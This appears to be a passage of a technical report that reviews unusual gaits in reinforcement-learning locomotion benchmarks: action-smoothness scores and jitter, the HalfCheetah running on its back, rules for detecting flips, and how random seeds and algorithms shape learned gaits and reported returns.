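Sm = 2/(n·f_s) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + Mₙfₙ)

Mᵢ is the amplitude of the wave with frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the number of control steps per second. Lower scores mean smoother control.

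A full HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps at 20 per second, which gives 500 frequencies up to 10 Hz, so the factor in front of the sum is 2/(500 × 20) = 0.0002. The jittering torque sequence from the start of this section is a single wave with amplitude 0.1 at 10 Hz, so its sum is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and its score is 0.0002.

The slow bang-bang sequence is a square wave with components at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 Hz, whose amplitudes are about 1.28, 0.44, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. Multiplying each amplitude by its frequency and adding the results gives 7.4, for a score of 0.0015. This is about seven times worse than the score of the pure-jitter sequence, even though the slow sequence has no jitter.

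This happens because the score multiplies frequency by amplitude, so large torques raise it even if they change slowly. Dividing the sum by the total amplitude instead would give an average frequency, about 3 Hz for the bang-bang sequence and 10 Hz for the jittering one. A high Sm means the control signal is rough, but the roughness can come from either rapid alternation or hard switching between the limits.

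A low score can also mean that the policy does very little. In a TD3 experiment on Hopper, *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) reports that one way of adding a smoothness penalty gave an excellent score of 0.053 but a return of only 317. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode earns about 1,000, so this policy must usually have fallen early.

### Scores on the standard tasks

Mysore and colleagues tested 11 independently trained agents per algorithm on Ant, comparing the ordinary algorithms with versions that use CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), their method for reducing jitter. CAPS adds two penalties to the training loss and does not change the reward. The first penalizes the difference between the policy's actions in successive states, and the second penalizes the difference between its actions in a state and in a randomly perturbed copy of that state.

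| Algorithm on Ant | Sm × 1,000 | Sm × 1,000 with CAPS | Return | Return with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 2.73 | 1.31 | 225 | 253 |
| SAC | 6.53 | 6.11 | 3,366 | 4,209 |
| TD3 | 9.09 | 7.89 | 3,088 | 3,872 |
| PPO | 6.09 | 1.60 | 3,735 | 4,257 |

DDPG's low score is not very informative because its agents had barely learned the task. TD3 was the roughest of the other three algorithms. Mysore and colleagues suggest that SAC and PPO are smoother because their stochastic policies explore better. CAPS reduced PPO's score by 74% but hardly changed SAC's.

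Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, trained ordinary PPO and seven smoothed versions on Ant, with nine seeds each and 1,000 test episodes per seed. On their smoothness measure, where lower is smoother, ordinary PPO scored 1.94, PPO with CAPS 1.11, and the smoothest version 0.70. But training lasted only 400,000 steps, and the ordinary policies had an average return of 833, less than an Ant earns by standing still, so the scores come from policies that had not yet learned to walk well.

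These scores are several hundred times larger than those of Mysore and colleagues, although the formula is the same. The two programs probably scale the amplitudes differently, so scores should be compared only within a paper.

Three papers from 2026 include Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Kwak and Hwang (2026) tested PPO and SAC in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, and Ahn and colleagues tested the same two algorithms. Ko and colleagues tested TD3 and SAC with five seeds and ten test episodes per seed. The table shows the scores without any smoothing method, with the mean return in brackets.

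| Paper | Algorithm | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and Hwang | PPO | 1.50 (1,434) | 1.71 (2,902) | 1.76 (2,654) |
| Kwak and Hwang | SAC | 1.72 (4,239) | 0.86 (3,349) | 0.82 (4,476) |
| Ko and colleagues | TD3 | 2.04 (4,749) | 3.06 (3,604) | 1.94 (4,596) |
| Ko and colleagues | SAC | 1.94 (5,001) | 0.71 (3,059) | 0.75 (4,771) |
| Ahn and colleagues | PPO | 1.46 (1,411) | 1.16 (2,658) | 1.68 (3,510) |
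| Ahn and colleagues | SAC | 2.29 (3,656) | 1.51 (2,656) | 1.27 (4,189) |

TD3 was again rougher than SAC, by a factor of more than four on Hopper and about two and a half on Walker2d, although the two were close on Ant. The ranking of PPO and SAC is less consistent. On Hopper, PPO's score was twice SAC's in Kwak and Hwang's experiments but lower than SAC's in those of Ahn and colleagues.

The papers are also not fully independent. Kwak and Hwang co-wrote both the paper by Lee and colleagues and the one by Ahn and colleagues, and Ko and colleagues built on Lee and colleagues' code.

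None of the five comparisons includes HalfCheetah or Humanoid in its main results. The closest evidence for Humanoid comes from a different task, in which a humanoid follows recorded human motions. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a controller trained without smoothness terms had more high-frequency energy in its actions than the baseline controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips.

### Whether jitter raises the return

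*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals to achieve high rewards. If so, removing the jitter should lower the return.

Smoothing did not lower the mean return in most of the recent experiments. The three 2026 papers in the table each propose a smoothing method and test it on two algorithms and three of the five bodies, which gives 18 comparisons with the ordinary algorithm. The smoothness score improved in all 18, and the mean return rose in 13. Many of the differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs, and each group tested its own method. Still, the results suggest that most of the jitter in these policies is a by-product of training and does not increase the return.

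Ahn and colleagues' experiments are the most informative, because their penalty on action changes starts at zero and grows steadily during training, so it interferes less with learning to move. With the penalty, the jitter score of their SAC policies on Walker2d fell from 1.27 to 0.42, while the return rose from 4,189 to 4,714. The return also rose in their other five comparisons on these benchmarks.

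TD3 on Hopper is the strongest evidence for the opposite view. Ordinary TD3 had the highest roughness score in the table, 3.06, and none of the six smoothing methods that Ko and colleagues tried matched its return of 3,604. Their own method reduced the roughness score to 0.24 and the return to 3,078. However, SAC with the same method achieved a return of 3,384 with a roughness score of 0.57, so a much smoother Hopper policy can come within about 6% of TD3's return. Jitter may account for the remaining difference, or the smoothing methods may interfere with TD3's learning.

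All these results concern policies with moderate returns, so a faster gait that depends on jitter could still exist. Passing a trained policy's actions through a smoothing filter would be a poor test for this. Mysore and colleagues found that filters can make a trained network overshoot, oscillate or lose control completely, because it didn't learn with the delay filters add. So a drop in return after filtering doesn't show that the jitter was useful. Retraining with a gradually increasing penalty on jitter avoids this problem.

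### Traveling by vibration

A stronger claim about jitter is that some agents move forward by vibrating their feet against the ground instead of stepping. The proposed mechanism is stick-slip motion, which relies on the limit to how much horizontal force friction can supply. For a foot pressed down with force N on a surface with friction coefficient μ, the limit is μN. A cycle has two phases:

1. The leg pushes backward gently, with a force F below μN. The foot sticks to the ground, and the body moves forward.
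2. The leg pulls the foot forward quickly, which takes more force than friction can resist. The foot slides forward along the ground and catches up with the body.

Friction pushes the body forward in the first phase and holds it back in the second. At a steady speed, the two effects cancel over a cycle, so

F · t_stick = μN · t_slip

where t_stick and t_slip are the durations of the phases. If the leg pushes at a quarter of the friction limit, the foot must stick for four times as long as it slips. With one control step for the slip, a cycle takes five steps, which is 0.25 seconds for HalfCheetah and 0.04 seconds for Hopper. The cycle can be shorter if the body also bounces, pressing the foot down harder during the push than during the slide.

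This mechanism does not require a simulator error, and engineers have built small robots that travel by vibrating flexible legs. A vibrating gait would still be a simulator exploit if its sliding depended on errors in the contact calculation, so it would need testing in a finer simulation.

HalfCheetah's control rate is too low for vibration to explain its high scores. At 10 metres per second and the maximum of 10 alternations per second, the body would have to advance a full metre per cycle, which is too far for a vibration. Vibration is more plausible in Hopper. A Hopper moving at half a metre per second earns a return of about 1,500 over a full episode, and at its maximum alternation rate it would need to advance only 8 millimetres per cycle.

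No primary report seems to document stick-slip travel in any of the five tasks, so the claim that these bodies move this way is best treated as anecdotal. The smoothness papers do not provide evidence for it, because their scores measure motor commands and not foot movement. A policy with a very high score can still take ordinary steps, since a heavy leg barely responds to a torque that reverses every few milliseconds.

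Confirming a stick-slip gait would require recording each foot's speed and contact force at every simulation step. The foot would stay on or very near the ground, alternately standing still and sliding forward, and the body would cover most of its distance while the foot stood still. Retraining with a different friction coefficient would be a further check, because a gait that depends on sliding should change more than one in which the feet leave the ground.

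## HalfCheetah running on its back

A video in Irpan's 2018 essay shows a HalfCheetah moving forward on its back, the best-known strange gait in these tasks. The agent had trained with Normalized Advantage Functions (NAF), a version of Q-learning for continuous torques. Irpan does not give the return, task version or number of runs, so the video shows that the gait exists but not how well it scores or how often it appears.

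### How NAF chooses torques

With a short list of actions, a Q-learning agent can compare all the predicted returns, but with continuous torques it would have to search for the best action at every step. NAF avoids the search by giving the prediction a fixed shape with a known peak:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the best action in state s, and V(s) is the predicted return for taking it. The matrix P(s) sets how quickly the prediction falls as the action moves away from μ(s). A neural network outputs all three. For a single joint, the formula is a parabola that peaks at μ(s). During training, the agent takes the action μ(s) plus random noise.

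Because a parabola has only one peak, NAF can represent only one best action in each state, even if a violent push and a gentle step would earn about the same reward. The noise then mostly produces actions close to that one, which may make it harder for the agent to abandon an early habit. Gaussian policies have the same limitation, though, and Irpan does not blame the algorithm.

### Irpan's explanation

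Irpan offers a guess about what happened during training:

1. While acting randomly, the agent earned more by falling forward than by standing still.
2. It repeated this until it fell forward consistently.
3. From there, it learned that one very strong push produced a backflip, which earned slightly more.
4. It repeated the backflip until that became consistent too.
5. By then, learning to move forward on its back was easier than learning to get up and run.

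He calls this his best guess and shows no earlier policies from the run that would confirm it, but the reward formula makes each stage plausible. HalfCheetah earns 20 points for every metre it advances, so a fall that carries it half a metre forward earns 10 points, while standing still earns nothing. Full torque at all six joints for one timestep subtracts 0.6 points, as much as 3 centimetres of travel earns, so even a small gain in distance outweighs the penalty. After the flip, a cheetah that lies still earns nothing more, but one that drags itself along at 1 metre per second earns up to 1,000 points over an episode.

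Elementary mechanics explains why a strong push could cause a backflip. When the rear foot pushes backward, the ground pushes it forward with a force F. This force acts at a distance h below the center of mass, so it turns the nose up, as in a motorcycle wheelie. If that foot carries the whole weight mg at a distance d behind the center of mass, the weight turns the nose back down. The nose rises when

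F · h > m · g · d

or, after dividing by the mass, when the forward acceleration exceeds g·d/h. If d and h are equal, the limit is 9.8 metres per second squared, which means gaining about half a metre per second in a single control step.

Irpan's last step needs qualifying because the agent never has to learn to get up. Every episode starts with the torso within about 6 degrees of its normal angle, so the agent could just stop doing the backflip. But if the flip takes one second, the agent spends only 20 of each episode's 1,000 steps upright and the rest on its back, so it gets better at moving upside down and has little chance to improve on its feet.

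Getting up would benefit an agent that can already run upright. Suppose a cheetah travels at 2 metres per second on its back and needs one second to right itself. It loses 40 points while getting up, but recovers them in two seconds if it then runs at 3 metres per second. An agent with no upright gait only loses the 40 points. Righting itself and running upright are each of little use without the other, so small changes to the policy don't reveal the benefit of combining them.

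Irpan gives a similar explanation for a failed run on Reacher, where a two-segment arm has to touch a target. The untrained network happened to output extreme torques, which made the arm spin rapidly. Stopping it would have taken several exploratory steps in a row, and the arm never stopped in that run.

### What the task allows

HalfCheetah's reward has no posture term, and its episodes never end early. The agent can detect that it is upside down, because the second of the 17 numbers it observes is the torso's angle, according to the Farama Foundation.

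By contrast, a Walker2d episode ends once the torso tilts by more than 57 degrees. A walker moving at 3 metres per second with 500 steps left would lose about 2,000 points by tipping over, 1,500 for distance and 500 in healthy bonuses. A HalfCheetah episode continues after the robot tips over, so the robot loses only the distance it would have covered while falling and, if its inverted gait is slower, the difference in speed afterwards. Tipping over doesn't end the episode for the cheetah in the DeepMind Control Suite either.

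### Local optimum or best available gait

Irpan describes the gait in the video as a poor local optimum. He reserves "reward hacking" for a clever solution that gets more reward than the one the designer intended, and considers such cases the exception. By this definition, a gait that scores below ordinary running isn't reward hacking, even though it looks absurd.

He describes the run as a failure, which suggests a low return, but comparing it with other runs would require the actual number. Even if the return was low, a better-trained inverted gait could still outscore upright running. High published returns don't rule this out, because papers usually report the score but not the body's orientation.

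A simulator exploit is the least likely of the three causes. Nothing in Irpan's account requires faulty physics, and a real machine could also push itself along on its back. But the back keeps touching the ground, so the gait depends heavily on how the simulator calculates contact, and repeating the run in a finer simulation would be a useful check.

The closest thing to a comparison of returns is in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which trained five HalfCheetah policies one after another to find varied gaits. The first was an ordinary PPO policy. In each later round, an episode earned the normal reward only if every earlier policy would have been unlikely to choose its actions. Otherwise, the algorithm replaced the normal reward with a bonus for unfamiliar actions.

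Screenshots of the results show three gaits, which the paper labels normal running, handstand running and upside-down running. The table gives the mean return over three seeds for each round. Each episode lasted 512 steps, so the speeds can be calculated from the returns, assuming the standard control cost.

| Round | Mean return (standard deviation) | Average speed in metres per second |
|---|---|---|
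| 1 (ordinary PPO) | 2,343 (882) | 4.6–5.2 |
| 2 | 1,790 (950) | 3.5–4.1 |
| 3 | 1,710 (1,394) | 3.3–3.9 |
| 4 | 859 (498) | 1.7–2.3 |
| 5 | 1,194 (640) | 2.3–2.9 |

Zhou and colleagues don't say which round produced which gait. If upside-down running came from a later round, the average return in that round was between 37% and 76% of ordinary PPO's. But returns varied widely around the averages. If the standard deviations describe the three seeds, at least one policy in the third round must have returned about 2,500 or more, which is above the average for ordinary PPO. It is unknown whether that policy ran upside down.

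The comparison also disadvantages the later policies, which had to avoid the earlier gaits while learning. All of these speeds are at most about half the 10 metres per second needed for a return of 10,000 over a standard episode, so they are weak evidence about the fastest gaits in either orientation.

Zhou and colleagues describe their gaits as local optima, but they also point out that requiring a policy to be different can keep it at a solution it would leave if trained on the normal reward alone. Continuing to train the upside-down policy on the normal reward alone would test this. If it stayed upside down and stopped improving, the gait would be a local optimum in the ordinary sense.

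One could directly test whether inverted running can compete with upright running by training two groups of agents on the same version of the task. One group would start each episode upright and the other on its back, and an episode would end if the body turned over. Each group would then practice in only one orientation, which removes the imbalance in Irpan's account. Comparing the best returns from many seeds would show which orientation the original reward favors. No such experiment seems to have been published.

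### Flipping at higher speeds

The cheetah also turns over when its controller has no trained policy. Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, tested ways to tune a planner called Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). At every step, MPPI simulates several randomly altered versions of its planned torques, averages them with more weight on the versions that do well, and executes the first action of the result.

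The researchers changed the HalfCheetah task because, they write, the body tended to turn upside down as its speed increased. They used the reward

reward = speed − 0.01 · (a₁² + … + a₆²) − inclination

and ended a run when the inclination went beyond 90 degrees in either direction. If the formula measures inclination in radians, a tilt of 45 degrees costs as much as 0.8 metres per second of speed. As printed, the formula subtracts the inclination itself and not its absolute value. If the code did the same, leaning in the negative direction would have earned extra reward, and only the 90-degree limit would have discouraged a flip that way.

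Irpan's explanation can't apply here, because it depends on habits that build up over many training episodes. MPPI's short planning horizon is a more likely cause. For HalfCheetah, the planner compared 10 torque sequences of 14 steps each, which last 0.7 seconds at the standard control rate. The planner can rank a lunge that gains distance within that time as the best plan, even if it leaves the body on its back afterwards.

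The available evidence suggests that speed and flipping are linked because a fast cheetah is hard to keep upright, rather than because turning over earns more reward. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, reports that near the best achievable performance, a cheetah that runs too fast may fall, causing a sudden drop in performance. If falling led to an equally fast inverted gait, the drop should be small. However, GEP-PG doesn't say how the body landed or whether the agent had practiced moving from that position.

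Guzman and colleagues also ran the task with the unmodified reward, and all their tuning methods did poorly. They suggest that this reward gives MPPI too little information. The result is consistent with the idea that flipping over lowered the score, but they don't report how often the cheetah flipped or how much reward it received when running on its back.

### How researchers define and prevent a flip

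The standard task has no definition of a flip, so researchers who want to prevent or study one have to write their own. Several come from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to avoid harmful states during and after training. Thomas, Luo and Ma built a variant called Cheetah-no-flip for *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) limits the height of one body part. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies agents that must request a reset when they get stuck. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) used a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to write a short program that detects a flipped cheetah.

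| Work | Condition | Meaning or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman and colleagues | torso inclination beyond 90° either way | the run ends |
| Thomas and colleagues | head touches the ground | the episode ends as a safety violation |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* | one body part leaves a set height range | the cheetah counts as fallen |
| *When to Ask for Help* | torso orientation beyond 120° | the state counts as irreversible |
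| *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* | torso angle beyond 90° either way | the cheetah counts as flipped |

These conditions don't always agree. A cheetah that dives onto its head without turning over violates the rule in Cheetah-no-flip but not the angle rules. The program written by the foundation model would wrongly report a cheetah as flipped if it landed on its feet after a complete backflip, because HalfCheetah's torso angle has no upper or lower limit and would then read about 360 or -360 degrees. Checking whether the cosine of the angle is negative avoids this error. The share of steps with a negative cosine would also be simple for papers to report alongside the return.

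That task defines the inverted position as irreversible, and it also gives the cheetah five times the usual torque. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) suggests that the body can sometimes recover even with coarse control. It uses skill discovery, in which an agent learns a range of distinguishable behaviors without a reward for any particular task. On version 3 of HalfCheetah, with five torque levels per motor and runs of 100 steps (five seconds), its agent learned forward flips, backflips and triple backflips. A body that completes several flips passes through the inverted position and out again. Getting up from rest may be much harder, because the body has no rotation to carry it over. The paper's figure marks the outcome of some flips as unknown.

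Researchers still have to add such a rule themselves. *SafeExplorer* (2026) added a termination rule to the Gymnasium HalfCheetah to count falls, with a penalty of 1 point when the rule ends an episode. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) ended Ant episodes after the body had been upside down for one second, but ran HalfCheetah with no such condition. None of the works described here reports how often ordinary training on the unmodified task ends in an inverted gait, and two runs of the same algorithm can differ because of the random seed alone.

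A rule that ends the episode does not always discourage flipping. Thomas and colleagues calculated how large a penalty must be to make it unattractive. They treat an unsafe state as permanent and charge a penalty C for every step after the agent enters it. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, the best policy always avoids the action when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards between −1 and 10, a penalty of about 2.2 points per step is enough.

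Ending the episode without a penalty corresponds to C = 0. With the same γ, H and r_max, the guarantee holds only if the lowest reward is at least about 1 point per step. An untrained cheetah often earns less than that, and its reward is negative whenever its control cost exceeds its speed. Flipping over to end the episode can then improve the return, so a termination rule may need an explicit penalty until the agent has learned to run.

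## How the random seed and the algorithm select a gait

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end in different gaits, because training amplifies any small advantage that the first random movements produce.

### How an early advantage becomes a gait

Take a HalfCheetah that could learn either to bound on both legs or to pull itself along with its front leg. One run might go like this:

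1. The untrained policy moves almost at random, and a few pulls with the front leg happen to carry the body forward.
2. The algorithm makes those torques more likely because they earned more than the other attempts.
3. The next batch of data therefore contains mostly front-leg pulls, and the policy gets better at them.
4. A first, clumsy bound now earns less than a practiced pull. The algorithm makes bounding less likely, even if a practiced bound would earn far more.

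With another seed, the policy could happen to bound successfully first, and training could then settle on that gait instead. Irpan explains the upside-down HalfCheetah in a similar way.

Exploration noise rarely dislodges a gait learned early in training, because the noise is usually drawn afresh at each step and a new gait needs a sustained change. Suppose bounding would increase the reward only if the noise at one joint exceeded one standard deviation in the right direction for ten steps in a row, which is half a second in HalfCheetah. The chance is 16% at each step and about 1 in 100 million for all ten, so a run of a few million steps would probably never contain such a sequence.

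*Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) gives an example from outside these benchmarks, a simulated infant that learns to roll over with PPO. Every trained model rolled only to the left or only to the right. Both directions should be about equally good for a symmetric body, so chance during training probably decided between them. One model that the researchers examined closely still used different support and movement patterns depending on its starting position.

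Chance also matters late in training. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained PPO with ten seeds on versions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d in the Brax simulator. They then updated the final policies with many random samples of training data and measured the return after each update. The standard deviation of the returns was 106 points in Ant, 234 in Hopper, 265 in HalfCheetah and 799 in Walker2d. The choice of data for an update can change a walker's return by hundreds of points, but this may mean only that the walker falls more often, since the experiment did not measure gaits.

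### Ten identical runs in two groups

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested how much the seed can change a published result. They ran TRPO ten times each on Hopper and HalfCheetah, using their best settings and changing only the seed. For each task, they randomly split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves.

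On HalfCheetah the two curves differed clearly (two-sample t-test averaged over training, t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). On Hopper there was no reliable difference (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). Ten runs of DDPG, split in the same way, did not give stable results on either task.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the same kind of split for TRPO on HalfCheetah. Its t and p values match those of Islam and colleagues to four decimal places, and the two papers share several authors. The papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, so the second is not an independent replication.

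All ten runs used the same algorithm and settings, so there was no true difference to detect. A sound test would give a p-value this low for only about one random split in 600, so either the split was very unlucky or the test made the p-value too low. The second explanation is plausible because the test covered whole training curves, and successive points on a curve are not independent.

*GEP-PG* checks this more carefully, using 40 DDPG runs on each of two tasks, one of them HalfCheetah. Repeated comparisons between random groups of 20 runs found a significant difference 0% to 5% of the time, depending on the test and the performance measure, which is about what one would expect from sound tests. The TRPO split is therefore better evidence that two five-seed averages can differ widely than that they usually do.

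Henderson and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals for mean returns, which show that a mean estimated from five seeds can be very uncertain. For PPO on HalfCheetah, the interval ran from 1,920 to 4,165, which corresponds to average speeds of roughly 2 to 4.5 metres per second. For TRPO on Hopper, it was much narrower, from 2,854 to 3,076.

### Connecting a return to a gait

The reports of these seed experiments do not describe how the bodies moved. Two groups of HalfCheetah agents with different returns may have different gaits, or the same gait at different speeds. Distinguishing these cases requires video or joint measurements.

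Henderson and colleagues provide such a link for Swimmer, which moves through a simulated fluid and is not one of the five bodies in this report's main comparison. A swimmer can get stuck in a local optimum where it curls up and flails, earning a return of about 130. The researchers used video of the learned policy to show that it was not really swimming. From the returns alone, a learning curve that rises to 130 and levels off would look like successful training.

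For humanoids, the evidence is less precise. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) trained several bodies on varied terrain with a reward based mainly on forward speed. The humanoid's behavior differed considerably between seeds, even with identical settings. Some of these differences coincided with differences in learning speed and final performance, which suggests that some runs had reached local optima. Other differences did not, which suggests that the runs had found different solutions of similar value. A low return may therefore indicate a different gait, but runs with equal returns may also have different gaits.

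### Why a five-seed mean may describe no run

Averaging returns across seeds can hide differences in gait. Suppose an algorithm is equally likely to find either of two HalfCheetah gaits, a slow one that always returns 2,000 and a fast one that always returns 6,000. A researcher runs five seeds and reports the mean.

| Runs with the fast gait | Chance of this result | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|
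| 0 | 3% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 16% | 2,800 |
| 2 | 31% | 3,600 |
| 3 | 31% | 4,400 |
| 4 | 16% | 5,200 |
| 5 | 3% | 6,000 |

In 94% of cases, no run achieved the reported mean return. For example, two fast runs and three slow ones give a mean of 3,600, which would correspond to a cheetah running at about 4 metres per second, but none of the five runs produced that speed.

Error bars can make this worse. The standard error for those five runs is about 980, so a plot of the mean with its standard error would show a band from 2,620 to 4,580. The returns from both gaits fall outside that band. Henderson and colleagues plot their results this way, as do many other papers.

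In this example, if two researchers each run five seeds of the same setup, their means will differ by at least 1,600 points about a third of the time, so their curves can look very different. A single gait that some runs learn better than others can also produce a wide spread of returns, so the spread does not prove that there are two gaits. Plotting every seed separately would reveal any clusters of returns, and a video from each cluster would show whether the gaits differ.

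Selecting seeds can hide one of the gaits. If the researcher in the example ran 30 seeds and reported the best five, all five would almost always use the fast gait, giving a mean of 6,000. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) selected the best five of 30 seeds for each agent when it could not otherwise reproduce published SAC results, and this brought its results much closer to the original ones. The paper calls the practice bad and used it only to investigate the discrepancy. The closer match does not prove that the original researchers selected their seeds.

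Deep reinforcement learning studies typically used few random seeds when these problems became known. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed in the field used five or fewer.

### Unusual gaits from evolution strategies

The choice of algorithm also affects which gaits appear, partly because algorithms explore in different ways. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, compared an evolution strategy with TRPO. Their method updates the policy's parameters θ with

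θ_new = θ + α/(nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here ε₁ to εₙ are random changes to the parameters, Fᵢ is the return of the policy with the i-th change, σ is the size of the changes and α is the learning rate.

Salimans and colleagues report that the evolution strategy learned "a very wide variety of gaits" on Humanoid, including walking sideways and backwards. They write that these gaits are "never observed with TRPO" and suggest that the two methods explore in qualitatively different ways. The reward permits both gaits because it depends on the direction the body travels, not the direction it faces.

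The timing of the noise is a plausible explanation. TRPO adds noise to each action, so the noise may push the body left at one step and right at the next. A change to the parameters lasts for a whole episode, so it can make the body turn or lean consistently enough to produce a sideways step.

The evidence for this difference is weak, however. Salimans and colleagues mention the gaits in a list of findings and do not say how many runs of either algorithm they inspected. They used six seeds for the evolution strategy on the other MuJoCo tasks. If 10% of TRPO runs ended in a sideways or backward gait, six runs would include no such gait 53% of the time, and it would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

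### A hundred seeds of random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, could do many more runs because their algorithm, Augmented Random Search (ARS), needs little computation. ARS also tests random changes to a policy's parameters, but its policy is only a matrix that multiplies the observations to give the actions. For each random change, ARS runs one episode with the change added and another with it subtracted. It then moves the matrix toward the versions with higher returns, dividing the step size by the standard deviation of the returns.

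The researchers trained ARS with 100 seeds on each task. They subtracted the healthy bonus from the reward during training because it had led ARS to policies that stand still. They restored the bonus for evaluation.

Mania and colleagues found that ARS produced many distinct gaits on Humanoid, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared on the seeds that trained more slowly. The paper doesn't give a count or a final return for each gait.

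They considered a return of 6,000 a meaningful threshold for Humanoid, and ARS reached it within 21 minutes on half of the seeds. But in a full episode, the healthy bonus supplies 5,000 of those points. The other 1,000 require an average speed of about 0.8 metres per second if the costs are small, which is a slow walking pace. A humanoid could plausibly reach that speed by hopping or walking backwards, so passing the threshold is little evidence of a normal gait. The best ARS policies achieved returns above 11,500, which require an average speed of at least 5.2 metres per second.

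ARS trained successful policies on about 70% of the seeds for every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded on only 20%. Yet in an earlier test with three seeds, ARS had reached its target return on Walker2d in an average of 24,000 episodes. If success meant the same in both tests and each seed had a 20% chance of success, all three would succeed less than 1% of the time. Mania and colleagues had probably chosen the settings that worked best on those three seeds, which would have made ARS look more reliable than it was.

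The seed affected ARS least on HalfCheetah, whereas the two groups of TRPO runs had differed clearly on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper. A body's sensitivity to the seed can therefore vary with the algorithm. Consistent results across seeds also do not show that an algorithm has found the best gait. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, ARS had a maximum average return of 5,024, compared with about 11,500 for SAC. Many ARS runs may have settled on a similar, slower way of running.

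### The same reward under different algorithms

*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer comparison of gaits. The FastTD3 algorithm is a version of TD3 that gathers data from many simulations at once and trains on very large batches. The researchers used it and PPO to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in MuJoCo Playground, a set of MuJoCo tasks. The two algorithms produced notably different gaits from the same reward.

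That reward had been tuned for PPO, so the researchers also made a version for FastTD3 with stronger penalties. They then tried both algorithms with both rewards.

| Reward | Gait with PPO | Gait with FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for PPO | natural walk | walk with abrupt arm movements |
| Tuned for FastTD3 | walk that is too slow | smooth, stable walk |

Seo and colleagues suggest that different algorithms may need different rewards to produce good behavior, and that return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice. Their comparison also shows that a natural gait from one algorithm is not enough to call a reward well designed. Designers usually adjust a reward until the gait looks right, and may therefore fit it to the particular algorithm they are using.

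The comparison shows images of only one gait for each combination, so the seed might account for some of the difference. Testing several seeds per combination would show whether the algorithm caused it. The comparison also doesn't give the four policies' returns. If FastTD3's abrupt arm movements earned more than PPO's natural walk under the PPO-tuned reward, PPO had failed to find a better-scoring gait; if they earned less, FastTD3 was stuck in a local optimum.

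*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports returns from a larger comparison but doesn't describe the gaits. It trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on another humanoid, the Unitree H1, with a reward for imitating recorded movements. Each algorithm learned 13 movements with five seeds. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 steps with all three, so the differences came mostly from the reward per step rather than earlier falls. Because that reward measures imitation, the robot probably moved differently under each algorithm, and was closest to the recordings under PPO. However, all three algorithms used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO better.

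Older work on a four-legged body supports this. *Learning walk and trot from the same objective* (2019) used two policy-search methods with different types of exploration, and a simulated quadruped learned both to walk and to trot. The controllers were open-loop (they followed a timed pattern without reacting to the body's state), so the result may not apply to the neural networks that usually control Ant.

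Different implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size and settings, and the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. A gait that a paper attributes to TRPO may therefore depend on details of the implementation used.

Training conditions can also matter more than the algorithm. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes videos of HalfCheetah agents trained in either one fixed environment or varied ones. With several algorithms, the cheetah ran with a fairly level body after training in the fixed environment and leaned forward after training in varied ones. The videos show only one run for each combination of algorithm and training condition, but chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the same change under several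 algorithms.

Exchanging trained policies between algorithms would help separate these influences. A researcher could continue training FastTD3's policy with PPO, using the same reward and several seeds. If the abrupt arm movements persisted, the natural walk that PPO learns on its own would mainly reflect where its search began. If they disappeared, PPO's updates would favor less abrupt arm movements even when training started from a different gait.

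## Standing still, diving and one-legged gaits

In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, an agent can earn reward early in training without learning to walk, either by standing still to collect the healthy bonus or by diving forward to gain some distance before the fall ends the episode. Duan and colleagues describe both as apparent local optima. Which one earns more reward depends on the size of the bonus, the risk of falling and how hard it is for the body to stand.

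### What standing still earns

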